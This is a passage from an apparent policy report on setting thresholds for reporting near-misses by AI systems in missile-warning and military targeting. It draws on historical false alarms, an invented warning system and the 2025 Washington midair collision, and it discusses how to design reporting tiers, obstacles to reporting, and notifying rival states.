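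Software can apply the limits test automatically. Like clause B of the House bill, the test doesn't require anyone to imagine a different outcome. The approvals could become more detailed. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon update its policies on AI systems that influence the use of force, with requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability.

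A limits test can also cover missed detections, which the other tests mostly ignore. The Strategic Command instruction defines a "false report" as a missile report that operators released although it did not meet the release criteria or the event never happened. A "mission failure" is a real missile event that met the criteria but for which an operator did not release a report. The main weakness of a limits test is that a system can be dangerously wrong while staying within its approved limits. Whoever writes the limits can also make them so wide that the system rarely breaks them.

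### Six events under five tests

The tests give conflicting results for the known cases. The silent override in the last row is a hypothetical case in which an operator rejects a false label early and tells nobody, and the software is within its approved limits.

| Event | Barrier | Response | Time | Probability | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False missiles on SAC's display, June 1980 | Yes | Yes, crews started engines | Unclear | Certain for a force movement, no agreed figure for a launch | Yes, a circuit was faulty |
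| Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Unclear | No known response | Unknown | Unknown | Arguable |
| Volk Field, 1962 | Yes | Yes, fighters headed for take-off | Yes | Certain for a force movement, unknown for a nuclear shot | Yes, the wrong alarm sounded |
| Second aircraft shot at by USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | Yes, the ship fired | Yes | Certain | Yes, IFF was faulty |
| Baltimore County school, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, armed police came | No | Certain | No |
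| Silent override | No | No | No | Probably below the line | No |

Four of the six cases are clearly reportable under the response test. The same four are reportable under the probability test, but only because an unwarranted action had already occurred, so calculating a probability would have added nothing to the decision to report. The calculation could still have helped to rank the cases afterwards.

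None of the tests clearly covers the Soviet false alarm of 1983, perhaps the most famous near-miss. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert had the system's highest confidence level, and Stanislav Petrov had orders to report it up the chain of command at once. It had passed the software's own checks but no human ones. A limits test might have covered it because Petrov called it a malfunction, but the satellites may have worked as their designers intended. The Irregular Warfare Center thinks retaliation would have been almost certain if he had passed on the warning, but the officers above him never had to decide, and some of them might have been as sceptical as he was.

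A short list of reportable events would help. If it included every false sign of an attack on an operational display, it would cover the false alarms of June 1980 and September 1983 without anyone having to estimate time or probability.

The Baltimore County case shows a weakness in rules that stop at the first successful check. The reviewers cancelled the alert 17 minutes before police arrived, so it passes the time test comfortably. Whether the alert passed a barrier is unclear, because the reviewers rejected it but a copy had already bypassed them and reached the principal's phone. Wei and Heim describe a similar loophole in American laws on data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report cases in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed the loophole. An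 exemption for alerts that a human has rejected would have the same flaw unless it also required that everyone who had received the alert knew it had been rejected.

The silent override is not reportable under any of the five tests. This is reasonable for a single override, since the operator caught the mistake with time to spare. But a thousand overrides could show that the software keeps making the same mistake, or that operators are becoming slower to notice it.

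These six events cannot show how much work each test would create, because five of them are known because they prompted a response or became famous. Counting the harmless cases too would help estimate that workload.

### Counting reports in an invented system

Suppose a warning system processes 10,000 harmless signals a year, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 100, as threats. Analysts pass 5% of these flags to a commander, so five a year get through. The commander acts on 10% of those, so the expected number of unwarranted actions is 0.5 a year, or an average of one every two years.

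Two of the tests need further assumptions. Suppose the commander orders at least a precaution, such as sending crews to their stations, in 40% of the cases that reach him. Suppose also that analysts make one in ten of their rejections late, with less than a quarter of the decision time left, and that every case that reaches the commander is late.

Now the headquarters replaces the analysts' separate radar display with the fused picture that the classifier uses. The classifier is no worse than before, but the analysts now often make the same mistakes it does. They pass 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, so 30 reach the commander and he acts on three.

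| Rule | Reports a year, analysts with their own source | Reports a year, analysts sharing the machine's picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report every false flag | 100 | 100 |
| Barrier: the flag passed the analysts | 5 | 30 |
| Response: a precaution or more | 2 | 12 |
| Time: less than a quarter left | 14.5 | 37 |
| Probability: above one in 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Limits: a false-flag rate above the approved 1% | 0 | 0 |
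| Expected unwarranted actions | 0.5 | 3 |

The danger has risen sixfold, but the classifier's test results are the same. If the contract sets a maximum error rate of 1%, the supplier has met it in both years. A limits test that covers only the software would produce no reports in either year. A rule that required a report for every false flag would produce 100 reports each year.

The change affects the probability test most. With separate sources, a new false flag has a 0.5% chance of causing an unwarranted action, because the analysts pass 5% of false flags and the commander acts on 10% of those. Of 100 false flags, only the five that pass the analysts exceed the one in 100 threshold, because each then has a 10% chance. After the change, every new false flag has a 3% chance, so all 100 are reportable. But the test works only if someone knows that the analysts' pass rate has changed. A unit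 that still believed it was 5% would report only the 30 flags that reached the commander.

This result can occur even if only some errors fool both the classifier and the analysts. Suppose that about 26 of the 100 false flags look convincing to anyone who sees the shared picture, and that analysts still pass only 5% of the other 74. They would then pass about 30 in total, so the commander would receive six times as many false alarms even if the analysts' judgement were as good as ever in three-quarters of the cases.

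This affects which remedy works. If the supplier retrains the classifier so that it no longer makes the 74 errors that analysts usually catch, its error rate falls from 1% to about 0.26%. But the analysts still pass all 26 convincing errors, so expected unwarranted actions fall only from 3 to 2.6 a year. Giving the analysts back their own source of data would reduce that number to 0.5, even if the classifier did not improve.

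Halving either the classifier's error rate or the analysts' pass rate would halve the danger if the other stayed the same. In this example, the dependence between machine and analyst is the bigger problem because it caused the whole increase in danger and a test of the classifier alone cannot detect it. A low pass rate isn't good by itself, since an analyst who rejects more false flags may also reject more real ones.

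Specialists worry about such dependence in real systems, though the invented numbers do not show how common it is. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that the Chinese military's attempts to fuse data from several sensors undermine its requirement for two independent kinds of detection. Shanahan warns that using AI across nuclear command could create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' understanding of a situation. Neither gives a pass rate like the 5% and 30% above, and no public source appears to have measured one in a working warning centre.

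### Finding the change in the log

If a unit recorded every false flag, about eight a month, it could quickly detect the change in its analysts' pass rate. The chance that two or more get through in a month is about 6% if analysts pass 5% of them, and about 74% if they pass 30%. If two or more got through in a month, the unit would therefore have good reason to look more closely, long before the commander acted on one.

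The records must include the flags that analysts rejected. If a safety office sees only that the number of flags reaching the commander has risen from 5 to 30, it cannot tell whether the analysts have become less careful or the classifier has started raising six times as many flags. The first problem calls for an independent data source, and the second for a different alarm threshold or a better classifier.

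For civil AI harms that accumulate gradually, Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators watch for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm instead of treating each case as an incident. They found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 assess incidents one at a time and so miss patterns across many minor events. Banks in Europe, by contrast, already have to combine related computer incidents that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues are mainly concerned with harms such as manipulation and psychological damage, so applying their proposal to analysts' pass rates goes beyond what they suggest. They also warn that a reliable baseline needs plenty of data, which a new warning system won't have.

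Regulators should be careful about measuring events against a baseline that can itself become dangerous. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) normally sets the threshold for a reactor shutdown or similar disturbance at a one in a million chance of core damage. The threshold can be higher at some plants, depending on how dangerous certain standard failures, such as an unrecoverable loss of feedwater, would be there. This keeps ordinary shutdowns out of the programme. If a warning centre similarly reported only events riskier than its usual false flag, the risk from a usual false flag could rise from 0.5% to 3% and the unit would still treat those flags as routine.

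### Testing analysts before they use the system

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* could help to supply the missing pass rate. It proposes a standard way to assess AI in the nuclear stockpile programme and in nuclear command. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework together, and the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American nuclear modernisation, so that officials considered AI risks when they decided which systems to buy.

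The memo recommends that testers study AI systems together with their human operators under realistic conditions, including when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would look for automation bias, made-up content from generative models, and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The results would be much closer to what the probability test needs than the classifier's accuracy alone.

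The proposal assesses systems before use and does not set a threshold for reporting near-misses, but its assessments could be used with one. Suppose testers give analysts 200 false flags mixed with real missile tracks, and the analysts pass ten of the false flags. The approval could then assume a 5% pass rate for false flags. If the operational log later showed a rate of 30%, the limits test would apply because the approval would cover the analysts as well as the software, and the limits row in the table would no longer be zero.

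Analysts in such a test may look harder for errors if they know they are being tested, and a simulation cannot fully reproduce the fear of a real attack. With ten passes out of 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. The first estimate would therefore be rough, and the unit would have to update it with its own records.

### Three speeds of reporting

A unit can use different tests for different purposes. It can report some events immediately, report others in a regular batch and leave the rest in the log. In the invented system, an event that met the response test could trigger an immediate report. Flags that came late or reached the commander without causing any response could go into a monthly report.

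| Tier | What falls into it | Events a year, separate sources | Events a year, shared picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate report | The misreading led to a precaution or more | 2 | 12 |
| Periodic report | It came late or reached the commander, but nobody responded | 12.5 | 25 |
| Log only | Analysts rejected it in good time | 85.5 | 63 |

A single unit could manage this in either year. The immediate reports, two in one year and 12 in the other, would go to people who could take equipment out of use, and the safety office would have time to examine the periodic reports. Software would record the rest, although someone would have to check the monthly totals.

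Nuclear regulators use a similar filter. The NRC has contractors screen operators' reports against a list of conditions, such as a lost power supply or a failed emergency pump. This removes about 85% of the reports before detailed analysis. In an annual report, the NRC counted 138 precursors over a decade, about 14 a year, and noted that the last significant one was in 2002. It also reports significant precursors to Congress. When a quick answer is needed, a separate NRC programme roughly assesses the risk within several days to help decide how large an inspection to send.

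Strategic Command's 2011 instruction already set different reporting speeds for different problems in theatre missile warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at a region. A unit that released a false report had to cancel it immediately by message and tell the recipients in a conference call. If the missile was real but the unit had reported the wrong type, it had to correct the report and explain any known cause in its daily situation report. An outage that lasted, or was likely to last, more than two minutes also required an immediate report. According to Hayes, a unit could disable its own link to users if necessary to stop a fault from sending more false data.

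Most of these rules are meant to correct what commanders believe during an event, so investigators would still need a second report to explain why an analyst believed there was a missile when there was none.

The instruction also shows why a single numerical threshold cannot suit every warning system. It required strategic warning to be unambiguous because a mistake could lead to nuclear war. In theatre warning, where missiles arrive sooner, commanders accepted an "increased likelihood of false event reports" in return for speed. A rule requiring every released false alarm to be reported immediately to a national office might produce a handful of reports from the strategic system and a great many from a theatre system.

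Gomez and colleagues also use tiers, but theirs sort incidents by the international response they need: coordination, an alert, or none. Near-misses normally reach only the alert tier. A few kinds of event, such as a developer's loss of control over a model, go straight to the coordination tier before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues justify this when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the harm.

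A false attack warning that reaches a commander during a crisis could meet all three conditions, since the classifier's supplier, the analysts and the commander may each know only part of what happened. However, Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on reports of Israeli AI targeting systems and discarded the case because existing civil rules exclude the military, although the framework itself proposes no such exclusion.

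### A stricter rule on alert

Strategic Command's instruction gives another example of a barrier that an alert can remove. In peacetime, it required an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a theatre missile message went out. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one action. The change saves time but makes an accidental release more likely.

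Suppose that during a two-week alert in the invented system, the analysts pass 30% of false flags and the commander acts on 30% of what reaches him. With about four false flags in that time, we would expect about 0.35 unwarranted actions. That is more than two-thirds of the risk from a whole calm year with separate sources.

A simple response would be to move each event up one tier while the alert lasts. A flag that analysts reject in good time would go into a daily report instead of staying in the log, and a late catch would require an immediate call. With only four false flags in two weeks, this would add little work, but the work would grow quickly if commanders also lowered the alarm threshold to avoid missing an attack. In that case, software should send the daily totals automatically, and crews should have to call only about flags that came late, reached the commander or caused a response.

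The stricter rule should also apply whenever a site switches to single-action release, loses an independent sensor or gives a lower rank permission to fire, because the official alert level does not always reflect these changes.

### What should be compulsory?

Wei and Heim treat the threshold as one part of a reporting system's design. Their framework has seven dimensions: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how far the risk has developed, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. They developed it for civilian general-purpose AI by drawing on nine American industries, so it needs some adaptation for warning centres.

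The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices. A system can help people learn from errors or hold someone responsible for them, but few do both well. Compulsory reports often go to a regulator that can impose penalties, and they usually concern serious harm. Near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, though Wei and Heim think it could also be compulsory. For severe AI incidents, they favour a short notice soon after discovery, with details later.

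The best argument for compulsory reporting above a clear threshold in warning systems is that units may most want to hide the most dangerous events. If reporting were voluntary, a commander could choose not to report an unnecessary engine start. The response test suits a compulsory rule because outsiders can check the unit's reports against dispatch records and engine logs.

The reporting test has to be precise. Wei and Heim recount that when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that problems were defects or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems it had disputed. Military units and contractors would have similar room to argue over "significant risk" or "serious concern", but much less over whether crews started engines.

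Below the reporting threshold, voluntary reports can cover things that no log records. An analyst might report that a display colour makes old tracks look new, or that she rejected a false alert only because she happened to know about a research launch. The most successful voluntary model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. Identifying details are removed from the reports, and reporters get some protection from penalties.

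American railroads copied this approach with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined the scheme, which NASA also ran, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since competition already discourages them from sharing information about their models. The armed forces can order their own units to take part, but they would need contract terms to get the same cooperation from suppliers.

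The logs should therefore be compulsory even where human reports are voluntary. If a unit could choose which rejected flags to record, nobody could calculate the analysts' pass rate. Software can keep the complete count, and people can add the explanations it cannot supply.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that a reporting system specify who must report and who is allowed to. A warning centre could require the duty commander to report immediately and the unit's safety officer to report periodically. It could also allow analysts, maintenance crews and the supplier's engineers to report anything below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

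Several reports of the same event can be useful because each person may know different details. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7% from other sources. At Kenwood, the reviewers knew when they had cancelled the alert, the principal knew which message she had read, and the police knew what the dispatcher had told them.

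## Do near-miss reports prevent accidents, and what keeps them from being made?

Reports of harmless errors are worth collecting only if they help people prevent harmful ones. The belief that they do owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance specialist who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. In the version of his ratio that the trade magazine ISHN repeats, there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near-misses for every major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing near-misses would also reduce major injuries.

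Critics such as the safety specialist Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records any more, and that serious injuries have not fallen at the same rate as minor ones. Heinrich's ratio also combines accidents that have different causes. Suppose a depot has 290 near-misses a year from people tripping over cables and ten from slipping crane loads, and only the crane loads can kill. Taping down the cables would eliminate nearly all the near-misses without preventing any deaths. The ratio varies too. In health care, the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) gives estimates ranging from 7 to 100 near-misses for each event that harms a patient.

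There is better support for the narrower claim that a near-miss helps to prevent an accident if the two share a cause and someone removes that cause. Naval Safety Command asserts that the organisational failures behind its worst mishaps are often present in similar near-misses, but it offers no test of this. The US Army's safety center, writing in Army Aviation, cites its own analysis to argue that people can learn as much from near-misses as from Class A mishaps.

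Direct proof that near-miss reports prevent accidents is hard to get because serious accidents are rare. The hypothetical warning system in the previous section caused an average of five unwarranted actions per decade. Even if reporting had no effect, about one decade in eight would have two or fewer. A unit that started collecting reports at the beginning of such a decade could easily credit them for a drop that was due to chance.

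### What the data held before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with PSA Airlines flight 5342 as the airliner approached Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to runway 33. The gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted west.

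After the accident, analysts searched radar data on 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The number of close encounters between airliners and helicopters depended heavily on what they counted as close:

| Distance between the aircraft | Encounters | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 |
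| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |

One collision followed, so the ratio of near-misses to accidents was about 15,000, 210 or 85 to one, depending on the definition of a near-miss, and no standard definition existed. Price (2026), who led the investigation's work on safety data, recalls in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted, and that the NTSB set up a special group to resolve the differences.

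The FAA already had software for finding dangerous encounters. It calculates a risk index from how close two aircraft are, how close they will come and how fast they are converging, then sends the worst cases to a review team. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 encounters around the airport. The reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots near the airport often took responsibility for seeing and avoiding each other, so two aircraft could pass very close without anyone breaking a rule.

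Cockpit alarm counts were misleading because the collision avoidance system suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, which is where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. Flights near the airport had 13.9 of these advisories per 10,000, compared with 21.7 nationally, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not the milder traffic alerts that continue at lower heights, so its reporting threshold also missed encounters below 900 feet during descent.

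Written reports were more informative. From February 2020 to October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport, or about 18 a year. Reports in this and other systems described complicated airspace, poor radio communication, one controller doing two jobs and helicopters flying too high. Investigators found similar problems in the collision. This overlap is much better evidence that near-misses and accidents share causes than any general ratio.

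In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area where the accident later happened. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group with helicopter operators, which proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. The group later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it said hotspots were for movements on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why the route had to stay. The FAA's own rules required annual reviews of helicopter charts, but it could not produce any records of these reviews for Washington. It removed the section of Route 4 from the charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the accident.

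The risk was harder to see before the collision than it looks in hindsight. The pilots' union, the controllers' union and PSA had all looked at safety data without seeing a raised risk of collisions with helicopters. Other airports probably have patterns that would look just as ominous after an accident there. But the difficulty of seeing the risk doesn't explain why the FAA turned down proposals about this stretch of river from the controllers who knew it best. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included both the failure to review available data and the failure to act on recommendations.

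A lower reporting threshold would have given the FAA more reports of a danger it had already heard about, but no rule required anyone to respond. If an official had been required to accept or reject the working group's proposal by a set date and give reasons, the group could at least have challenged those reasons. The Army introduced a modest rule of this kind in 2025, when it began sending each near-miss report to the reporter's unit safety officer, who must respond in some way.

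The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved. Before that, helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

### How a lucky escape can make people bolder

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near-miss they know about. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from events in which chance prevented a failure. Managers count such an event as a success and so feel safer afterwards.

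In one of their experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Since both groups had the same failure data, this suggests the difference came from how people interpreted the near-misses.

Part of that reaction could be rational, because an escape is some evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. Dillon and Tinsley therefore separate the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. Suppose a procedure failed in ten of its first 100 uses, then succeeded three times by luck. The observed failure rate falls from 10% to 9.7%, which hardly justifies a bolder decision. But someone who thinks mainly of the last three uses may feel that the procedure is safe.

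Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Participants made decisions about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise threatened by a hurricane, and an oil rig facing a storm.

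The wording of a report could therefore affect what its readers do. The same event can be reported as "Analyst rejected false track, no action taken", which describes a disaster that did not occur, or as "One analyst rejected the track because she had a separate radar display, which the unit will lose in March", which describes one that almost did. Both reports can be true, so a form with fields for which check stopped the error and what would have happened without it should produce more useful reports than a form with a field only for the outcome.

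These experiments apply less directly to errors that a safeguard catches, because Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance. If a second sensor works as designed and disproves a false track, the unit has some reason to trust that sensor more. It is a mistake to be equally reassured by an officer's lucky phone call, as Sagan thought officials were when nuclear alarms ended well. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report explains how the error was caught.

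### Why people don't report

The Pentagon commissioned CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, to study near-miss reporting. In *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting*, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) compared the information that military and civilian systems collect. They also interviewed 13 civilian specialists, from fields such as health care, construction, retail and food services, and six people who knew the armed forces' systems.

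Nana and colleagues concluded that reporting depends on a supportive culture, shared definitions and feedback to the people who report. They also recommended ranking reports by how bad the event could have been, collecting data automatically where possible and looking for trends. They called these "promising practices" but did not verify that any of them reduces accidents. The six military systems they describe included ones for bird strikes, parachute drops and cranes, as well as general safety databases. None was designed specifically for missile warning or targeting, where secrecy and the speed of decisions may create different obstacles.

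Fear of blame is the best-known obstacle. ABS, which sets safety standards for ships, lists discipline, embarrassment and legal liability among the reasons people don't report near-misses. The NTSB found this fear at the FAA, where some staff spoke to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. One safety specialist waited until her retirement was final before describing required reports that were never made and harassment when she objected to unsafe practices. Controllers at the Washington tower, however, said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting programme.

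Workload can stop people who intend to report. In a survey of 199 nurses on COVID-19 wards, 78% intended to report near-misses but only 20% did, according to PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. The nurses mentioned exhaustion, poor organisation and fear of punishment. A missile crew on alert might behave similarly, in which case it would report least when its misreadings were most dangerous.

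The Army's records before the collision show how few reports a voluntary system can collect. Its near-miss system held 24 aviation events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near Reagan National. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Pilots described safety paperwork as their company safety officer's job. When investigators asked about the reporting systems, the pilots did not explain why they used them so little. The NTSB suggested possible reasons from earlier research, including the effort involved, fear of consequences and doubt that a report would change anything. It recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out.

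Secrecy kept people who held different parts of the evidence from combining it. Only the Army could see its near-miss database. Airlines shared data through a protected programme that the Army did not take part in, and even the NTSB received only summaries of the pilots' reports. Restrictions would be stricter in a warning centre. An analyst might be unable to tell the supplier which object its classifier had mislabelled, because the sensor's capabilities are classified. She could perhaps still send the software version, the type of error and the time it took to correct, and an engineer with the right clearance could examine the rest.

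Pressure from superiors can make a dangerous practice seem too ordinary to report. Controllers at Reagan National handled more traffic than they thought wise and talked of "making it work". Supervisors often had one controller handle both helicopters and airliners. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring them to log when and why they combined the two jobs. Combining them was a precursor in the sense that it weakened a barrier, and one controller was doing both jobs on the night of the collision.

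A military commander has even more influence over subordinates than a tower manager does. If a captain's next promotion depends partly on how reliable his ship appears, his crew may hesitate to report that its IFF keeps failing. Routing reports around him would help, but could leave him unaware of a fault in his own ship. He needs the technical warning at once, and an independent safety office needs a copy that he cannot withdraw.

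### What non-punitive reporting can and can't do

The standard remedy for fear of punishment is a system that does not punish the reporter, such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA sponsors. NASA codes each anonymised report by subject and puts it in a public database. It also alerts the authorities that could fix a problem and publishes newsletters that airlines use in training. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) describes similar independent systems for North American and British railways, and notes that ease of use, anonymity and feedback affect whether people report.

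NASA's database contained 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters in Washington from 1988 to 2024. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot reported flying about 300 feet above a helicopter that he never saw and that controllers had not warned him about. He suggested better separation between landing airliners and helicopters on the river. The system had reduced the fear and effort of reporting enough for him to write, but NASA had no power to move helicopter routes.

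Anonymity is also harder to provide in a warning centre than in civil aviation. Thousands of airline crews fly every day, so removing a name and flight number hides a pilot fairly well. But if only three analysts were on duty when a false track appeared at 3:12 a.m., anyone with the roster can guess who wrote the report. Protection from punishment therefore matters more than anonymity in a warning centre, and the House bill's protected disclosures could provide some of that protection.

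Protecting people who report near-misses can also shield misconduct. A supervisor who repeatedly switched off a sensor to avoid paperwork should not escape discipline by reporting it first. Safety programmes usually protect honest mistakes but not deliberate violations or crimes. This line is hard to draw when a whole unit has adopted a forbidden shortcut. Punishing the person who reports it would leave everyone else using it quietly, so the unit's commanders should first find out why the shortcut was normal.

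### Too many reports, or too little trust

Even if fear no longer kept anyone from reporting, the reports might go unused. ISHN suggests that busy managers who receive one or two extra near-miss reports a week will probably do nothing with them. The Washington data show how much larger the volume can be. Between March 2013 and March 2024, controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace, of which 90, or about one in 1,900, concerned close calls between helicopters and airplanes.

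The large number of reports was manageable once somebody knew what to ask. The FAA used an AI model to sort them into themes, and its summary mentioned evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33. Nana and colleagues also suggest using language models to sort near-miss reports. People would have to check some of the reports the model marked as unimportant, because its mistakes there would otherwise go unnoticed. They would also need to keep the original text, since a summary can leave out details that later prove important.

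Sampling can reduce the work further. The 20 warning systems in the earlier example produced 4,600 false alarms a year. An office that studied a random tenth would read 460, or about two each working day. If one fault caused 5% of the alarms, the sample would include about 23 of them, enough to notice a pattern. But a single extraordinary event would have only a one in ten chance of being selected. Sampling therefore suits routine errors that analysts reject in good time, while anything that moved forces or reached a commander needs a full review.

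Automatic logs avoid both the paperwork and the reluctance to report. Radar data showed helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year, while airline pilots reported about 18 close calls a year. The two figures cover different events and periods, and pilots had no reason to report when they had each other safely in sight, which radar data don't record. But the gap suggests how much written reports can miss. Even perfect recording achieves little if reviewers dismiss everything it finds, as the 874 flagged encounters show.

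Trend reports let an office respond to a pattern without treating every case as an emergency. They need a stable denominator, such as reports per 1,000 tracks, and comparison with the logs. Suppose a unit has 100 near-misses in each of two years, and its staff report 20 in the first and 40 in the second. The count has doubled because staff report more willingly, although the danger is the same. A commander judged on the count will want it to fall, and the easiest way to lower it is to discourage reports. ABS adds that trends may take years to appear, so old reports are worth keeping and rereading.

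A more serious objection is that constant reports of false alarms could teach crews to ignore a correct alert. Designers of collision avoidance systems worried about this too, and they set the 900-foot cut-off partly to limit nuisance alerts. In simulations of the Washington collision, a newer system reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90% when engineers let it give advisories down to 300 feet.

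Software could record suppressed alarms without disturbing the crew. For example, it could store the advisory it would have given at 400 feet, which would show engineers where an alarm might have helped. A warning centre could log scores below its alarm threshold for the same purpose. Crews who hear only about a classifier's false alarms will trust it too little, so a monthly bulletin should also report how many test launches it identified correctly. Some loss of trust may be deserved, however. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have benefited from knowing how often their software had mistaken aircraft for missiles.

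### Learning from an AI system already in service

Testing before deployment can't find every error, so the response to reports has to continue while a system is in use. In the Asser Institute paper *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) proposes two ways to do this. The authority that approves a weapon would review it again as evidence arrives from the field, and commanders would watch for new failures during operations and adapt how they used the system. Kwik accepts that some first accidents are unavoidable, but argues that the spirit of the laws of war requires armed forces to prevent them from happening again once they could know about the risk.

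One of his hypothetical cases involves drones that mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in the region's traditional clothing. Extensive testing has missed the error because it occurs only from a particular angle, and several platoons have the same accident within a month. Suppose instead that operators catch these errors before anyone dies, and that each of ten platoons catches one every five months on average. A platoon commander would probably treat hers as a one-off. An office that received all the reports would see about two a month and could check whether the people in the images were dressed alike.

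In the other case, officers under pressure write urgently to a language model that helps them analyse targets. The model responds by favouring speed over accuracy and misidentifies civilians. A report that recorded only the wrong target would not reveal the cause. Investigators would need to compare the officers' exact messages with calmer messages about similar targets. Testers might never have written so urgently, because they knew no real lives were at stake.

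Both cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how often such failures happen or whether repeated assessment would catch them in time. Kwik also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and he acknowledges that operational and logistical constraints often keep them from following their own doctrine. In his examples, reassessment begins only after civilians have died. A near-miss threshold would start it earlier, provided that whoever receives the reports has the authority to restrict the drones in that region, change the instructions for using the model or withdraw either from service.

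## When should a near-miss be reported to another state?

In every reporting system described so far, reports go to people on the reporter's own side. A near-miss can also frighten another state, whose officers may see bombers starting their engines or a missile crossing the border without knowing that someone made a mistake. A government might tell a rival about such an event to reassure the rival while the danger lasts, or afterwards so that both sides can learn from the error.

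A message meant to calm a rival has to arrive before the rival acts, perhaps within minutes, and can be two sentences long. It helps only if the rival has noticed something or soon will. If the analyst in the opening example rejects a false track and no forces move, a call to the other capital would worry people who had seen nothing. A message meant to share lessons can wait until engineers know the cause, and can be useful even if the rival saw nothing, but it has to include the technical details that armed forces most want to hide.

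A low threshold would also make each report easier to ignore. If the United States had told Moscow about all 147 possible threats to North America that Hart and Goldwater counted over eighteen months, it would have sent nearly two messages a week. Soviet officers would probably have given little attention to the one that came while bomber crews were starting their engines.

### Unidentified objects and the risk of war

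The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war in September 1971. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications. The duty applies only "if such occurrences could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Other articles require notice of a possible accidental nuclear detonation, and advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond the launching state's territory toward the other side.

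An officer can tell from a display whether an object is unidentified, but deciding whether it could create a risk of war requires judging how two governments might react. The agreement sets no minimum probability for that risk. The US military's Nucflash code relies on a similar judgement, so an officer who sends a Nucflash report also raises the question of whether to tell the other state.

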